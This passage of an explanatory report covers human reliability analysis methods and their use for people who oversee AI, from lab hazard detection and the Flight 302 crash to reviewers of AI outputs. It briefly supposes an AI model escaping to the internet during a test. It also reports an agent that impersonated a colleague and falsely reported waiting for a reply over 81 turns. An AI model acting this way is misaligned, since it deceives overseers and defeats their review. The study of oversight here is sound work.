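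The formula also treats the conditions as separate, which is questionable here. If nobody checks the labels because the whole team is short of time, the two conditions partly describe the same problem, and multiplying by both counts the overlap twice. Counting only the time shortage gives an estimate of 0.04.

For the same labeller, SPAR-H gives an answer close to HEART's 0.08 only if the analyst rates the available time as barely adequate. Judging whether a photo shows a crack is a diagnosis and pressing the key is an action, so the HEP is 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011 with normal time and 0.11 with barely adequate time. An analyst who wanted the methods to agree could probably choose ratings that made them agree.

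There is seldom much reason to rely on either estimate for labelling, because a reviewer can measure the HEP directly by rechecking a sample of labels. The recheck also shows which photos the errors affect, which the calculated 0.08 can't. HEART is more useful before labelling starts, when a manager has to choose a quota and decide whether to pay for checking. It suggests that each of the two conditions doubles the number of errors, but this result follows directly from the proportions the analyst assumed.

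### A person and an AI looking for the same hazards

Dependence also affects claims about how well people and AI systems work together. Zhou and colleagues created LabSafety Bench to measure how well AI models recognise dangers in scientific laboratories. They concluded that current models were unsafe for this use because none exceeded 70% accuracy in identifying hazards. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, objects that this conclusion treats the AI as the only safeguard, when in practice a researcher is also looking for hazards.

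Radpour's main example is a person who finds 80% of hazards and an AI that finds 70%. If their errors are independent, both miss a hazard in

0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06,

or 6% of cases. An AI that fails the benchmark's threshold could therefore cut the number of missed hazards from 20% to 6%. For a tired person who finds only half of the hazards, the same AI would cut it from 50% to 15%.

The argument against a fixed threshold is sound, because a tool that misses 30% of hazards can still be a useful second check. How much it helps depends on how independent its errors are of the human's. Radpour recognises this and calls correlated errors the most dangerous case, such as when people uncritically accept wrong AI output. Radpour argues that an AI adviser's errors should be largely unrelated to human lapses of attention, because an AI doesn't get tired or used to cutting corners. The paper gives no measurements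 of how often the AI and the human miss the same hazard.

THERP's equations roughly estimate how much this matters. In the middle column of the next table, the person looks first and the AI checks, so the equations apply to the AI's 30% miss rate. With moderate dependence, for example, the AI misses (1 + 6 × 0.3) / 7 = 40% of the hazards that the person missed, and the joint miss rate is 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. In the last column, the AI goes first, so the equations apply to the person's 20% miss rate.

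| Dependence | Both miss: person first, then AI | Both miss: AI first, then person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 6% | 6% |
| Low | 6.7% | 7.2% |
| Moderate | 8% | 9.4% |
| High | 13% | 18% |
| Complete | 20% | 30% |

Low or moderate dependence removes little of the benefit in Radpour's case. High dependence removes half of it if the person looks first, and nearly all of it if the AI does. If dependence is complete and the AI looks first, the two together miss 30% of the hazards, which is more than the person would miss alone. This could happen if the person stopped looking for hazards and only read the AI's list.

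The order matters because an AI that checks after the person can't distract them from hazards they have already noted. It can still miss the same hazards the person missed, perhaps because they are hard to see or because both lack some piece of knowledge. When the AI goes first, the person may also look less carefully wherever it has flagged nothing.

In the breast-screening experiment described earlier, the AI's prompts raised the readers' median miss rate from 29% to 61% for cancers that the AI missed. THERP's equation for high dependence would predict (1 + 0.29) / 2 = 64.5%, and the one for moderate dependence 39%. The readers in this small experiment therefore came close to high dependence.

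Even with independent errors, 6% is optimistic, because it assumes that the person acts on every correct warning. Suppose they dismiss 20% of the AI's correct warnings about hazards they had missed themselves. The share of hazards that gets through is then

0.2 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.088,

or 8.8%. Radpour acknowledges that the benefit depends on people's willingness to act on the AI's prompts. The paper also cites hospital studies in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This means that the AI prevented about 45% of the errors, whereas one with a 70% detection rate would prevent 70% if its errors were independent and doctors always followed its correct advice. The AI in those studies may simply have been less accurate, but doctors who ignored it or shared its errors would produce the same result.

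False alarms could reduce the benefit further. Radpour regards them as a minor problem compared with a missed hazard. But dealing with false alarms takes time, and a shortage of time for catching errors has one of the larger multipliers in HEART. A researcher who spends the morning dismissing warnings may find fewer than 80% of hazards on their own.

THERP's equations were made for human tasks, and there is no reason why an AI's errors should follow them. The fractions of one-twentieth, one-seventh and one-half are convenient points on a scale, and the analyst chooses among them by judgment. With miss rates this high, the equations can even produce impossible results. For the tired person who misses half of the hazards, high dependence gives a joint miss rate of 0.5 × 0.65 = 32.5%, although the AI misses only 30% in total. This happens because N in the equations is the failure rate under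 independence, whereas the benchmark measures the AI's average over all hazards, including those that people find hard.

If a laboratory can measure how often people and the AI miss the same hazards, it doesn't have to choose a level of dependence. It could set up 500 known hazards, have people look for them without help, and run the AI on the same set. If people miss 100 and the AI misses 40 of those, the joint miss rate is 40 / 500 = 8%. This test would reveal hazards that are hard for both, but not the effect of people relying on the AI. To measure that effect, the laboratory would have to repeat the test with people who can see the AI's warnings, and count how many hazards they find that the AI missed.

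## Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 and methods that model how people think

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after starting its take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A false reading from one sensor had led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX down repeatedly. MCAS was conventional automation, with rules written by engineers rather than learned from data. But the pilots were in much the same position as people who oversee an AI system, because they had to work out what the software was doing and correct it.

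The pilots found the right switches and cut the power that MCAS was using, but restored it about two and a half minutes later. Error tables such as THERP's are a poor guide to what went wrong in the cockpit because they give the probability that someone omits a step or picks the wrong switch, but can't explain why a crew would undo a step it had done correctly.

### From error tables to cognition and context

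Jafarli and Al-Douri write in *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents* that THERP, HEART and other early methods treated the operator much like a mechanical or electrical component. A second generation of methods gave more weight to the conditions that influence people, and a third is meant to model how those conditions cause errors. The division into generations is rough, since Jafarli and Al-Douri put SPAR-H in the second even though its multipliers work much like HEART's.

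One reason for the change was the error of commission, in which someone takes a wrong or unnecessary action rather than skipping a step. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators reduced the emergency cooling because a misleading instrument made them think the reactor system had too much water. They correctly carried out the wrong plan, and part of the core melted. To predict an error like that, an analyst has to work out what the crew would believe.

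CREAM, whose base probabilities Sexton and colleagues used for maintenance technicians, also has a simpler version that starts from the conditions people work under. The analyst rates nine conditions, such as training and available time, and counts how many make people more reliable and how many make them less reliable. These counts determine which of four control modes applies. Erik Hollnagel, who developed CREAM, gave each mode a range of error probabilities. The ranges are wide and overlap, so this version is better for finding tasks that need closer study than for estimating error probabilities precisely.

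| Control mode | How people choose what to do next | Probability of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic | they plan ahead, with time to spare | 0.000005 to 0.01 |
| Tactical | they follow a known procedure | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Opportunistic | they react to whatever stands out | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| Scrambled | they act almost at random, as in a panic | 0.1 to 1 |

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, published ATHEANA in 2000. An analyst using the method starts by looking for "error-forcing contexts", combinations of equipment conditions and human factors that make an error likely. The analyst then multiplies the probability of the context, the probability of an unsafe act in that context, and the probability that nobody corrects it in time. If a context arises once in 1,000 operations, half of all crews then make the error, and 40% of those don't correct it in time, the result is 0.001 × 0.5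 × 0.4 = 0.0002. The overall probability is low because the context is rare, but one in five crews that meet it will make the error and not correct it in time. An analyst who knows about the context can try to remove it. The method relies on experts to imagine such contexts in advance, and they may not think of the one that matters.

### Five functions and 20 factors in IDHEAS-ECA

In 2006, the NRC's commissioners asked for a single method or guidance on when to use each one. The agency's researchers also needed to analyse work outside the control room, such as setting up portable equipment after a flood. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, which the agency published in 2022, describes the method they developed.

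IDHEAS-ECA divides an action into five mental and social functions. Suppose that an alarm goes off during a cybersecurity test because the AI model has reached the internet, and an engineer has to stop it. She could fail at any of these:

- detection, if she doesn't notice the alarm;
- understanding, if she thinks the traffic is part of the simulation;
- decision-making, if she chooses to keep watching when she should end the test;
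- action execution, if she disconnects the wrong machine;
- coordination between teams, if she and the contractor each expect the other to act.

In this method, each of these is a cognitive failure mode. Its likelihood depends on 20 performance influencing factors (PIFs), the method's term for performance shaping factors.

| Group | Factors |
| --- | --- |
| Environment and situation | access to the workplace; visibility; noise; heat, cold and humidity; resistance to movement |
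| System | how clearly the system shows its state; interface; equipment and tools |
| Personnel | staffing; procedures; training; teamwork and organisation; work processes |
| Task | information; familiarity of the scenario; complexity; interruptions and multitasking; mental fatigue; time pressure and stress; physical demands |

Three of the task factors set the base probability of a failure: missing or unreliable information, an unfamiliar scenario and complexity. The other factors have weights that raise it. IDHEAS-ECA adds the increases, whereas HEART multiplies them. If poor training has a weight of 3 and a bad interface a weight of 4, the base probability rises by a factor of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, compared with 12 if the weights were multiplied. The difference grows with every factor, so an analyst who finds many problems is less likely to get an absurd result with IDHEAS-ECA.

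Adding up the probabilities of the cognitive failures gives Pc, the chance that the engineer fails even though she has enough time. The analyst calculates the chance that she runs out of time, Pt, separately. Both the time she needs and the time she has are uncertain, and Pt is the probability that the first exceeds the second. She succeeds only if neither kind of failure happens, so the overall human error probability (HEP) is

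HEP = 1 − (1 − Pt)(1 − Pc).

Suppose she needs 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 6, and the model takes 30 minutes on average to do harm, with a standard deviation of 8. If both times follow a bell curve, the margin averages 10 minutes with a standard deviation of √(6² + 8²) = 10, so Pt is about 0.16. The table adds an assumed Pc of 0.03 and compares two improvements.

| | Pt | Pc | Overall HEP |
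| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original arrangement | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.185 |
| Training that halves Pc | 0.16 | 0.015 | 0.173 |
| Alarm that sounds 10 minutes earlier | 0.023 | 0.03 | 0.052 |

Training hardly helps here because the engineer's main problem is time. A method that treated time as just another multiplier could hide this. But the formula treats the two kinds of failure as independent, and they may not be. An engineer who misunderstands the alarm for ten minutes and then works out the problem has used a third of her time.

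### How one sensor misled the pilots and the software

The most detailed record of Flight 302 is the final report of Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022). Just after lift-off, the reading from the left angle-of-attack sensor, a vane that measures the angle at which air meets the aircraft, jumped to 74.5°. The right sensor never read more than 15.3°. The false reading set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made his airspeed and altitude displays read too low. No direct warning of the disagreement between the sensors appeared because, according to Jafarli and Al-Douri, it was an optional feature that the airline hadn't bought.

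The French investigation agency BEA, which read the flight recorders, compared the crew's actions with the procedure for a stall warning. Under that procedure, pilots should hold the column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and the autothrottle (which controls engine power), and lower the nose. The captain lowered the nose but left the autothrottle on, and the engines stayed at take-off thrust. He also tried three times to engage the autopilot. When it engaged, its target speed was a false minimum above the aircraft's 340-knot limit, so it lowered the nose to accelerate. It disconnected itself after 33 seconds.

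MCAS could activate only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were retracted, and both conditions now applied. It moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. The stabiliser's setting runs from 0 (fully nose-down) to 17, with 4 as neutral. Pilots can also move the stabiliser electrically with switches on the control column or by hand with a wheel.

| MCAS activation | Crew's response | Stabiliser setting |
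| --- | --- | --- |
| First | two seconds of electric trim | fell from 4.6 to 2.1 |
| Second | nine seconds of electric trim, then power cut off | 2.3 at the cut-off |
| Third | power still off | no movement |
| Fourth | power restored, with two short trim inputs just before | fell from 2.3 to 1 |

With the power off, the crew had to turn the wheel by hand, but at that speed the air pressed too hard on the stabiliser for them to move it. The first officer tried for a few seconds and reported that it wasn't working. After the fourth activation, the nose kept dropping even though the pilots were pulling on the column with up to 110 lb (about 50 kg) of force.

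The recorder didn't log the positions of the cut-off switches. Investigators inferred that the power was back on because the recorder registers the pilots' electric trim only when both switches are in the normal position. In the published transcript, the crew don't discuss why they restored it. A few seconds earlier the captain said "Put them up", which may have referred to the switches.

### Five tasks and 13 failures

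Jafarli and Al-Douri, engineers at the University of Oklahoma, used Phoenix, a third-generation method, in their 2026 analysis of the flight. Phoenix divides a crew's work into gathering information, deciding and acting. It starts with a crew response tree, which resembles THERP's event tree but follows the exchanges between people and the system. At each branch, the analyst uses a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into a larger one, to find the relevant crew failure modes. Phoenix has 19 of these modes, and Jafarli and Al-Douri also use a twentieth, "no action taken", which C. S. Levine proposed in 2025 to distinguish late actions from those never taken.

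They built their tree from the checklist for a runaway stabiliser (one that keeps moving without a command from the pilots). The tree has five branches, one for each task the crew should have performed. They identified 13 occurrences of seven failure modes across these tasks, of which one was in gathering information, three were in deciding and nine were in acting.

| Task | Failures attributed to the crew | Failures that might have happened |
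| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold the control column | none | too much force |
| Disengage the autopilot | misunderstood the checklist; failed to adapt it; took no action | took too long |
| Disengage the autothrottle | didn't respond to the stick shaker; took no action | took too long |
| Cut off power to the stabiliser | acted too late | took no action |
| Trim the stabiliser by hand | misjudged why the wheel wouldn't turn; wrongly used electric power | took no action |

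The two researchers conclude that all 13 failures were "observed", but their own description attributes only eight to the crew and presents the other five as possibilities. All five are failures to act correctly. Such failures therefore make up nine of the 13 listed, but only four of the eight that the researchers say took place.

The tree is still more informative than a verdict of pilot error. It connects the crew's failure to reduce thrust with the wheel that wouldn't turn two minutes later, and it suggests that restoring the power was an attempt to solve that problem. An analyst using THERP's tables could easily have recorded two unrelated errors.

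### A Bayesian network of causes

Phoenix's next step is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect's probability depends on its causes. In Jafarli and Al-Douri's version, factors such as training, stress and noise lead to failure mechanisms, such as losing attention or misunderstanding what the aircraft is doing, and these lead to the failure modes.

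A hypothetical example with one cause, one mechanism and one error shows the arithmetic. Suppose that 5% of trained crews and 40% of untrained crews misunderstand a system. Crews that misunderstand it choose the wrong remedy 20% of the time, and crews that understand it do so 1% of the time. The chance of a wrong remedy is then

0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.02

for a trained crew, and

0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.01 ≈ 0.086

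for an untrained one. The calculation also works backwards. If an untrained crew has chosen the wrong remedy, the chance that it misunderstood the system is 0.08 / 0.086, or about 93%.

For Flight 302, Jafarli and Al-Douri give the example of operating the control column incorrectly by using too much force, one of the five errors that they don't attribute to the crew. The base probability of this error is 0.00029, or about one in 3,400. High stress and reduced attention raise it to 0.0008, or one in 1,250. Trimming by hand had the highest error probability of the five tasks, followed by tasks such as disengaging the autopilot and autothrottle.

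To combine the failures, the researchers added probabilities where any one failure was enough and multiplied them where several had to happen together. Multiplying can undo some of the network's work. Suppose that the untrained crew in the example can make two different errors, each with the probabilities above, and that both are needed for an accident. Multiplying the two results gives 0.086² ≈ 0.007. But both errors are more likely in the same crews, those that misunderstand the system, so the true figure is

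0.4 × 0.2² + 0.6 × 0.01² ≈ 0.016,

more than twice as high. This is the dependence that THERP handles with its five levels. A Bayesian network can calculate it directly, but only if the analyst keeps the shared cause in the final step.

### Hindsight in the analysis

Jafarli and Al-Douri chose their checklist knowing how the flight ended, but the crew didn't know which one applied. MCAS didn't move the stabiliser until more than a minute after the stick shaker began. Until then, the evidence pointed to a stall or a faulty airspeed reading, each with its own procedure. BEA thinks the pilots probably never saw the messages that their speed and altitude displays disagreed. A tree drawn before the accident would have needed a branch for choosing the procedure, which may have been the hardest part of the job.

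The flight records also cast doubt on some of the failures. The crew cut off the power 48 seconds after moving the flap lever, and MCAS couldn't activate until the flaps were up. Whether that was too late depends on how quickly a crew could reasonably be expected to diagnose the problem. The captain's lowering of the nose was at least a partial response to the stick shaker. The first officer was right that the wheel wasn't working for him, even if he didn't know why. Jafarli and Al-Douri also write that he neither acknowledged nor complied with the captain's request to keep to the runway heading. In EAIB's transcript he does pass the request to air traffic control, though 23 seconds late and after the captain has repeated it twice.

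The probabilities are weaker evidence than the tree. Jafarli and Al-Douri took the base values and multipliers from Levine's 2025 work and didn't test them on pilots. They find it reasonable that the probabilities were lowest for holding the column and cutting off the power, because the crew succeeded at both. But one crew's success is weak evidence of how often others would fail, and the researchers knew about it when they decided which factors applied. They also call the method robust, but showing that would require testing it on other flights, ideally before anyone knew the outcome.

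### How investigators weighed the design and the crew

The Ethiopian investigators blamed the design. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces their probable cause, which was the "repetitive and uncommanded" nose-down inputs from MCAS after the false reading. According to AirInsight, they concluded that these inputs made the aircraft uncontrollable and that the crew's workload had risen sharply just after lift-off. BEA objected that all the contributing factors they listed also concerned MCAS.

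The NTSB, the US agency that also investigated the Tempe crash, accepted that MCAS was part of the cause but wanted the crew's performance included. It argued that "appropriate crew management of the event" under existing procedures would have saved the aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. BEA similarly wanted to add that the crew missed procedures, used too little electric trim and failed to reduce thrust, and that the captain persisted with the autopilot.

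The agencies also disagree about the sensor. EAIB attributes its failure to production defects that caused intermittent faults. BEA cites the sensor's manufacturer, which concluded from tests that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off. The dispute matters less for the design of MCAS, since a single false reading could trigger it in either case.

National interests may have influenced these judgments. The Ethiopian state owns the airline, and EAIB answers to Ethiopia's transport ministry. Boeing is an American company, and a US regulator had certified its aircraft. BEA's criticism of the crew carries some weight because France helps build Airbus, Boeing's rival, and had no obvious reason to protect Boeing.

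Training is part of both explanations. According to Jafarli and Al-Douri, the pilots' preparation for the MAX hadn't covered MCAS. After MCAS contributed to the crash of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, regulators ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions for countering it but required no formal training. BEA notes that Ethiopian Airlines sent out the information only through an electronic document system, so the airline couldn't be sure that crews had read and understood it. Both this and Boeing's decision to let MCAS rely on one sensor were latent conditions.

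Although a crew could have recovered, most crews might not have. The day before the Lion Air crash, different pilots had the same problem in the same aircraft and landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. Two of the three crews known to have faced a false MCAS activation lost their aircraft. If only 5% of crews failed in such conditions, the chance of losing at least two aircraft out of three would be 0.7%. Three cases are too few for a good estimate of the failure rate, but they suggest that the task was much harder than Boeing had assumed.

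The NTSB had itself criticised that assumption in 2019, when it examined Boeing's safety assessments for MCAS and made seven recommendations to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing had expected pilots to recognise and correct an unwanted nose-down movement quickly. Its simulator tests had reproduced only that movement, without the stick shaker and other warnings that a failed sensor would also set off. Boeing made this error in predicting human reliability years before either crew took off. An ATHEANA-style search for error-forcing contexts might have exposed it if someone had asked what else the pilots would see and hear.

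### The missing software branch

The crew response tree begins after the sensor has failed and has no branch for the software, so Jafarli and Al-Douri can use it to compare crew actions but not design changes. If a false reading occurs once in 100,000 flights and half of all crews then crash, the risk is one crash in 200,000 flights. Training that cut the crews' failure rate to 10% would lower that risk to one in a million. If MCAS acted only when two sensors agreed, and they failed independently, two false readings would coincide about once in ten billion flights. Birds or ice could damage both sensors at once, so the real benefit would be smaller, but it could still far exceed that of training.

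In its summary of the changes that allowed the MAX to fly again, the FAA (2022) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and its repeated activation as the second. The revised software compares readings from both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree too much.

Jafarli and Al-Douri present their work as a step towards analysing how people and AI work together, and say that failure modes for the AI side have yet to be defined. An analyst could derive some failure modes for MCAS, such as "acts on one false reading" or "activates again after the pilot's correction", from the rules its engineers wrote. Engineers don't write down such rules for a system that learns from data, so an analyst couldn't use this method there.

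## How well HRA predicts and whether it fits AI systems

Sexton and colleagues didn't check their error probabilities against real work orders, and Jafarli and Al-Douri didn't test theirs on other flights. Many other users of human reliability analysis (HRA) haven't checked their estimates either, because the errors they worry about are too rare to count. Researchers have therefore tested HRA methods on tasks where they could observe errors, mainly in nuclear power.

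### Known tasks and simulated emergencies

In 1997, the British researcher Barry Kirwan published a validation of THERP, HEART and JHEDI, a quicker method from the nuclear fuel industry. He gave practising analysts descriptions of tasks and asked them to estimate the error rates, which he knew but they didn't. Most of their estimates fell within a factor of ten of the known rate, and no method was clearly the most accurate.

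This test covers only part of an analyst's job. Kirwan's analysts started from a description of the task, whereas an analyst at a power station has to find out which steps matter and what could mislead the crew. An analyst who overlooks the critical step will get a poor estimate even with good tables.

Two later studies tested more of the process, an international one at Halden in Norway and an American one in a US plant's training simulator. In both, reactor crews dealt with simulated emergencies, and teams of analysts who hadn't seen the results predicted how likely the crews were to fail at particular actions and what would cause them trouble. The American researchers had more than one team apply the same method, so they could separate differences between analysts from differences between methods.

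Teams that used the same method could reach very different probabilities. Much of the difference arose before any arithmetic, because the teams had different ideas of what the crew would see and find difficult. The calculation can add to the spread, as in the earlier HEART example, where two reasonable judgments of how rushed a labeller was gave estimates that differed by a factor of two.

Simulator studies can't confirm a small failure probability because few crews are available. If ten crews all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The studies are therefore a better test of whether analysts can identify the hardest actions and explain why they are hard than of whether an estimate such as 0.001 is correct. None of these studies tested predictions about people who label data or check an AI system's work.

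### What an estimate within a factor of ten supports

Suppose inspectors at the bracket factory examine 1,000 cracked brackets a year, and an analyst estimates that they miss 1%, or ten brackets. If the estimate is right to within a factor of ten, the true number is between one and 100.

That is enough for some decisions. If the factory would buy a second camera only to prevent more than 200 misses a year, it doesn't need one. If the limit is 20, the estimate isn't enough to decide, and the factory should measure the miss rate.

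Two estimates can each be within a factor of ten of the true value and still rank two tasks in the wrong order. For example, an analyst might estimate error probabilities of 0.001 and 0.05 for tasks whose true values are 0.01 and 0.005. Because the two estimates can be wrong in opposite directions, their order is certain only when they differ by more than a factor of 100. Comparisons are usually safer when one analyst makes both estimates, because a habit of overestimating would raise both. This may be why Swain and Guttmann trusted their numbers for comparing designs within a plant.

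Uncertainty also grows when an analyst multiplies estimates. If an inspector misses 1% of cracks and a checker misses 10% of those the inspector missed, the analyst would predict that 0.1% of cracks get past both. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, the true rate could be from 0.001% to 10%, even before allowing for dependence between the two people.

For common errors, checking that an estimate is within a factor of ten of the true rate tests almost nothing. An estimate of 0.1 would pass whether people made the error 1% of the time or every time. People who oversee AI often err at rates in this range. In the mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors catch 60% or 90% of the software's errors needs a much more precise method.

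### Skogstad and Bye on using HRA for AI

HRA specialists disagree about whether their methods suit AI systems at all. In *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) raise three main difficulties, based on their own experience and interviews.

One problem is that the methods have fixed lists of task types and performance shaping factors (PSFs), and nobody set the values in those lists with AI in mind. An analyst can still fit AI into the existing factors. For example, SPAR-H's ergonomics factor already covers the quality of software, and its complexity and training factors might also apply. But the multipliers could be badly wrong. A language model that writes clear, fluent answers might earn a favourable rating for its interface, which would lower the estimated human error probability (HEP). But in Wen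 and colleagues' study, evaluators accepted more wrong answers after training had made a model's arguments for them more believable. Skogstad and colleagues would ideally create new task types and factors for AI.

They also point out that a model with billions of parameters is already hard to predict, and that if it keeps learning after the analysis, any description of how people work with it soon goes out of date. Users then have to keep updating their understanding of the model, which is hard to express as a rating for training.

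Their remaining concern is the human role. An organisation may give a supervisor the final decision, but as the AI improves, the supervisor may rely on it more, understand it less and respond more slowly. The supervisor can gradually stop influencing the decision without anyone having planned it. Skogstad and colleagues warn that analysts could easily be too optimistic about someone who almost never acts but must suddenly take control. They add that AI can affect reliability indirectly by changing staffing, workplace culture and the status of a profession.

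Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, is more confident about the existing methods. He works at the Halden project and writes about nuclear control rooms. He accepts that automation can create new ways for people to fail, but doubts that AI-based automation adds more, because "it is the human role towards technology that is important". Most modern methods start from what the person has to do, so he thinks analysts can still use them. An operator must notice a language model's diagnosis, understand it, decide whether to accept it and act, just as with a diagnosis from older software.

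The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Skogstad and colleagues concede that supervisory roles fit many current uses of HRA. Bye doubts that people can still intervene after long periods of monitoring, and worries that a generation that has only reviewed work may lose the ability to review it. In both papers, people remain in control of hazardous plants for the foreseeable future, and neither paper contains new measurements of how people perform with AI.

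Bye seems right that the structure of the methods still applies, since the functions in IDHEAS-ECA describe a person checking an AI reasonably well. But that doesn't make the old probabilities correct, and his argument gives no reason to think they are. He also probably underestimates how much the technology inside the system matters. As he notes, some machine learning programs always give the same output for the same input, whereas language models can invent things. A reviewer can learn where a predictable program goes wrong, but this is much harder when the errors vary.

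Bye suggests keeping operators alert and active by having a language model give them a random mix of good and bad advice. He calls this a wild idea. It resembles Stein's proposal to plant errors for regulators to find, and it would also produce data for estimating an HEP. It would create a new hazard in a live control room, so a simulator would be a better place to try it.

### Remote staff who supervise driverless fleets

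Driverless taxi companies already have the kind of supervisors that Skogstad and Bye discuss. *Human-Autonomy Teams* (Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues, 2025) examines which PSFs apply to remote staff who help a fleet of cars that drive themselves under defined conditions. It uses IDAC, a model of how control-room crews gather information, decide and act, and extends many of the model's factors to the cars' software.

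| Group of factors | Remote worker | Car's software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisation and system | number of cars per worker; training; procedures | testing; updates |
| Individual | attention; fatigue; experience | sensor condition; computing capacity; maturity of the system |
| Situation | network delay; limited view; sense of urgency | weather; traffic; road layout |
| Team | awareness of roles; trust; communication | alarms that leave enough time to step in |

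The left-hand column supports Bye's view. Most of these factors would be familiar to an analyst of control rooms. An investigator looking into the Waymo worker's wrong answer in the Austin school bus case could usefully ask how clear the picture was, how long the worker had to answer, and how many other cars were waiting.

Before a service starts, an analyst could study factors such as the number of cars per worker. Suppose each car needs one minute of help an hour. A worker with 15 cars is busy a quarter of the time, so a new request has roughly a 25% chance of having to wait. With 30 cars, the worker is busy half the time and the chance rises to roughly 50%. Correa-Jullian and colleagues note that remote workers are meant to help in situations that aren't critical to safety, but that real traffic may leave no time to tell which situations those are.

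The right-hand column is less convincing. The researchers acknowledge that software makes decisions in a fundamentally different way from people, and that cars in one fleet shouldn't differ from one another as people do. Listing computing capacity beside human attention may help a team consider the whole system, but it doesn't justify applying a human multiplier to the car.

*Human-Autonomy Teams* identifies factors but does not estimate HEPs. *Operational safety hazard identification methodology for automated driving systems fleets* (Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues, 2025), the same group's hazard analysis of a fleet without safety drivers, also identifies what could go wrong and who is responsible for preventing it. A company could calculate an HEP from its own records, but nobody outside Waymo can do so for Austin, because the number of questions is not public, only the wrong answer.

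### People who review software agents

Companies increasingly give AI agents long tasks and have people check the results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that reviewers can't check more code just because agents produce more. It also notes that nearly all of its evidence on oversight predates agents that work through long tasks. A programmer who accepts or rejects one suggested function has a very different job from one who must check changes to several files after an agent has run commands and revised its plan.

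Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a case that illustrates the difficulty. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for information. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer who read only the last few messages would think the colleague was just slow to reply.

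In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, half of the original errors occurred within the first 18% of the run. In 72% of runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure, but the agents usually didn't act on it. A language model did the classification, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that the reviewer's hardest step is often detection, or finding one early mistake in a long record.

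Many organisations can't afford to have someone check every result, so they need a rule for choosing which ones to check. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested such a rule with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about medical records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system stated its confidence in its answer. Answers above a chosen level of confidence went through automatically, and the rest were to go to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

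R = c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the share of answers that go through automatically, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the share of reviewed cases that people get right.

Two of the systems, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76% overall, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its errors. About 84% of the Sonnet 5 answers that would be accepted without human review were correct, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

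The estimated reliability of the two arrangements differed, at 82.8% with GPT-5.4 and 85.6% with Sonnet 5, so Sonnet 5 needed less review and was still more reliable. Chatrath and colleagues chose each confidence level on half of the cases, with a safety margin, and tested it on the other half. They couldn't set the review share exactly because each system used only certain confidence values. When they also counted serious faults in how a system had reached its answer, the gap in review share narrowed from 9.6 percentage points to 5.3.

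The most important number for HRA is h. No one reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, an HEP of 0.1, and then repeated the calculation with other values.

| Assumed success of reviewers | Review needed, GPT-5.4 | Review needed, Claude Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
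| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

The gap between the two systems almost disappears with perfect reviewers, but grows to 27 points with reviewers who are right 80% of the time. The finding that similar accuracy can require very different amounts of review therefore depends partly on human reliability, which the researchers didn't measure.

HRA could supply a value for h, but probably not a precise enough one. As in the labelling example, SPAR-H would give an HEP of 0.011 with normal time and 0.11 with barely adequate time. An analyst who used 0.011 would expect people to review 27% to 29% of GPT-5.4's answers, while one who used 0.11 would plan for at least 39%. An HEP of 0.2 would raise the figure to 69%, although 0.2 is well within a factor of ten of 0.1.

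Reviewers may also do worse on the cases they receive than on an average case, because the system sends them its least certain answers, which may be hard for people too. Chatrath and colleagues recognise this, but their main calculation uses one value of h for every case. If reviewers got only 70% right under the arrangement planned for GPT-5.4, its reliability would fall to about 75%, just below the target.

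### Data for an error probability in labelling or AI review

Analysts can measure an HEP instead of assuming one. For labelling, this means comparing a random sample of labels with labels from people who didn't rely on the same instruction. The record should include the version of the instruction, the labeller's workload and any suggestions shown on the screen beforehand. If a model proposes each label and a person only confirms it, that is a different task, and an HEP from unaided labelling no longer applies.

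Measuring how well reviewers check AI outputs requires two error rates, one for approving wrong outputs and one for rejecting correct ones. Overall accuracy can hide a high rate of wrong approvals, which are the more dangerous error. If 95% of an agent's outputs are correct, a reviewer who approves everything is 95% accurate but catches no errors.

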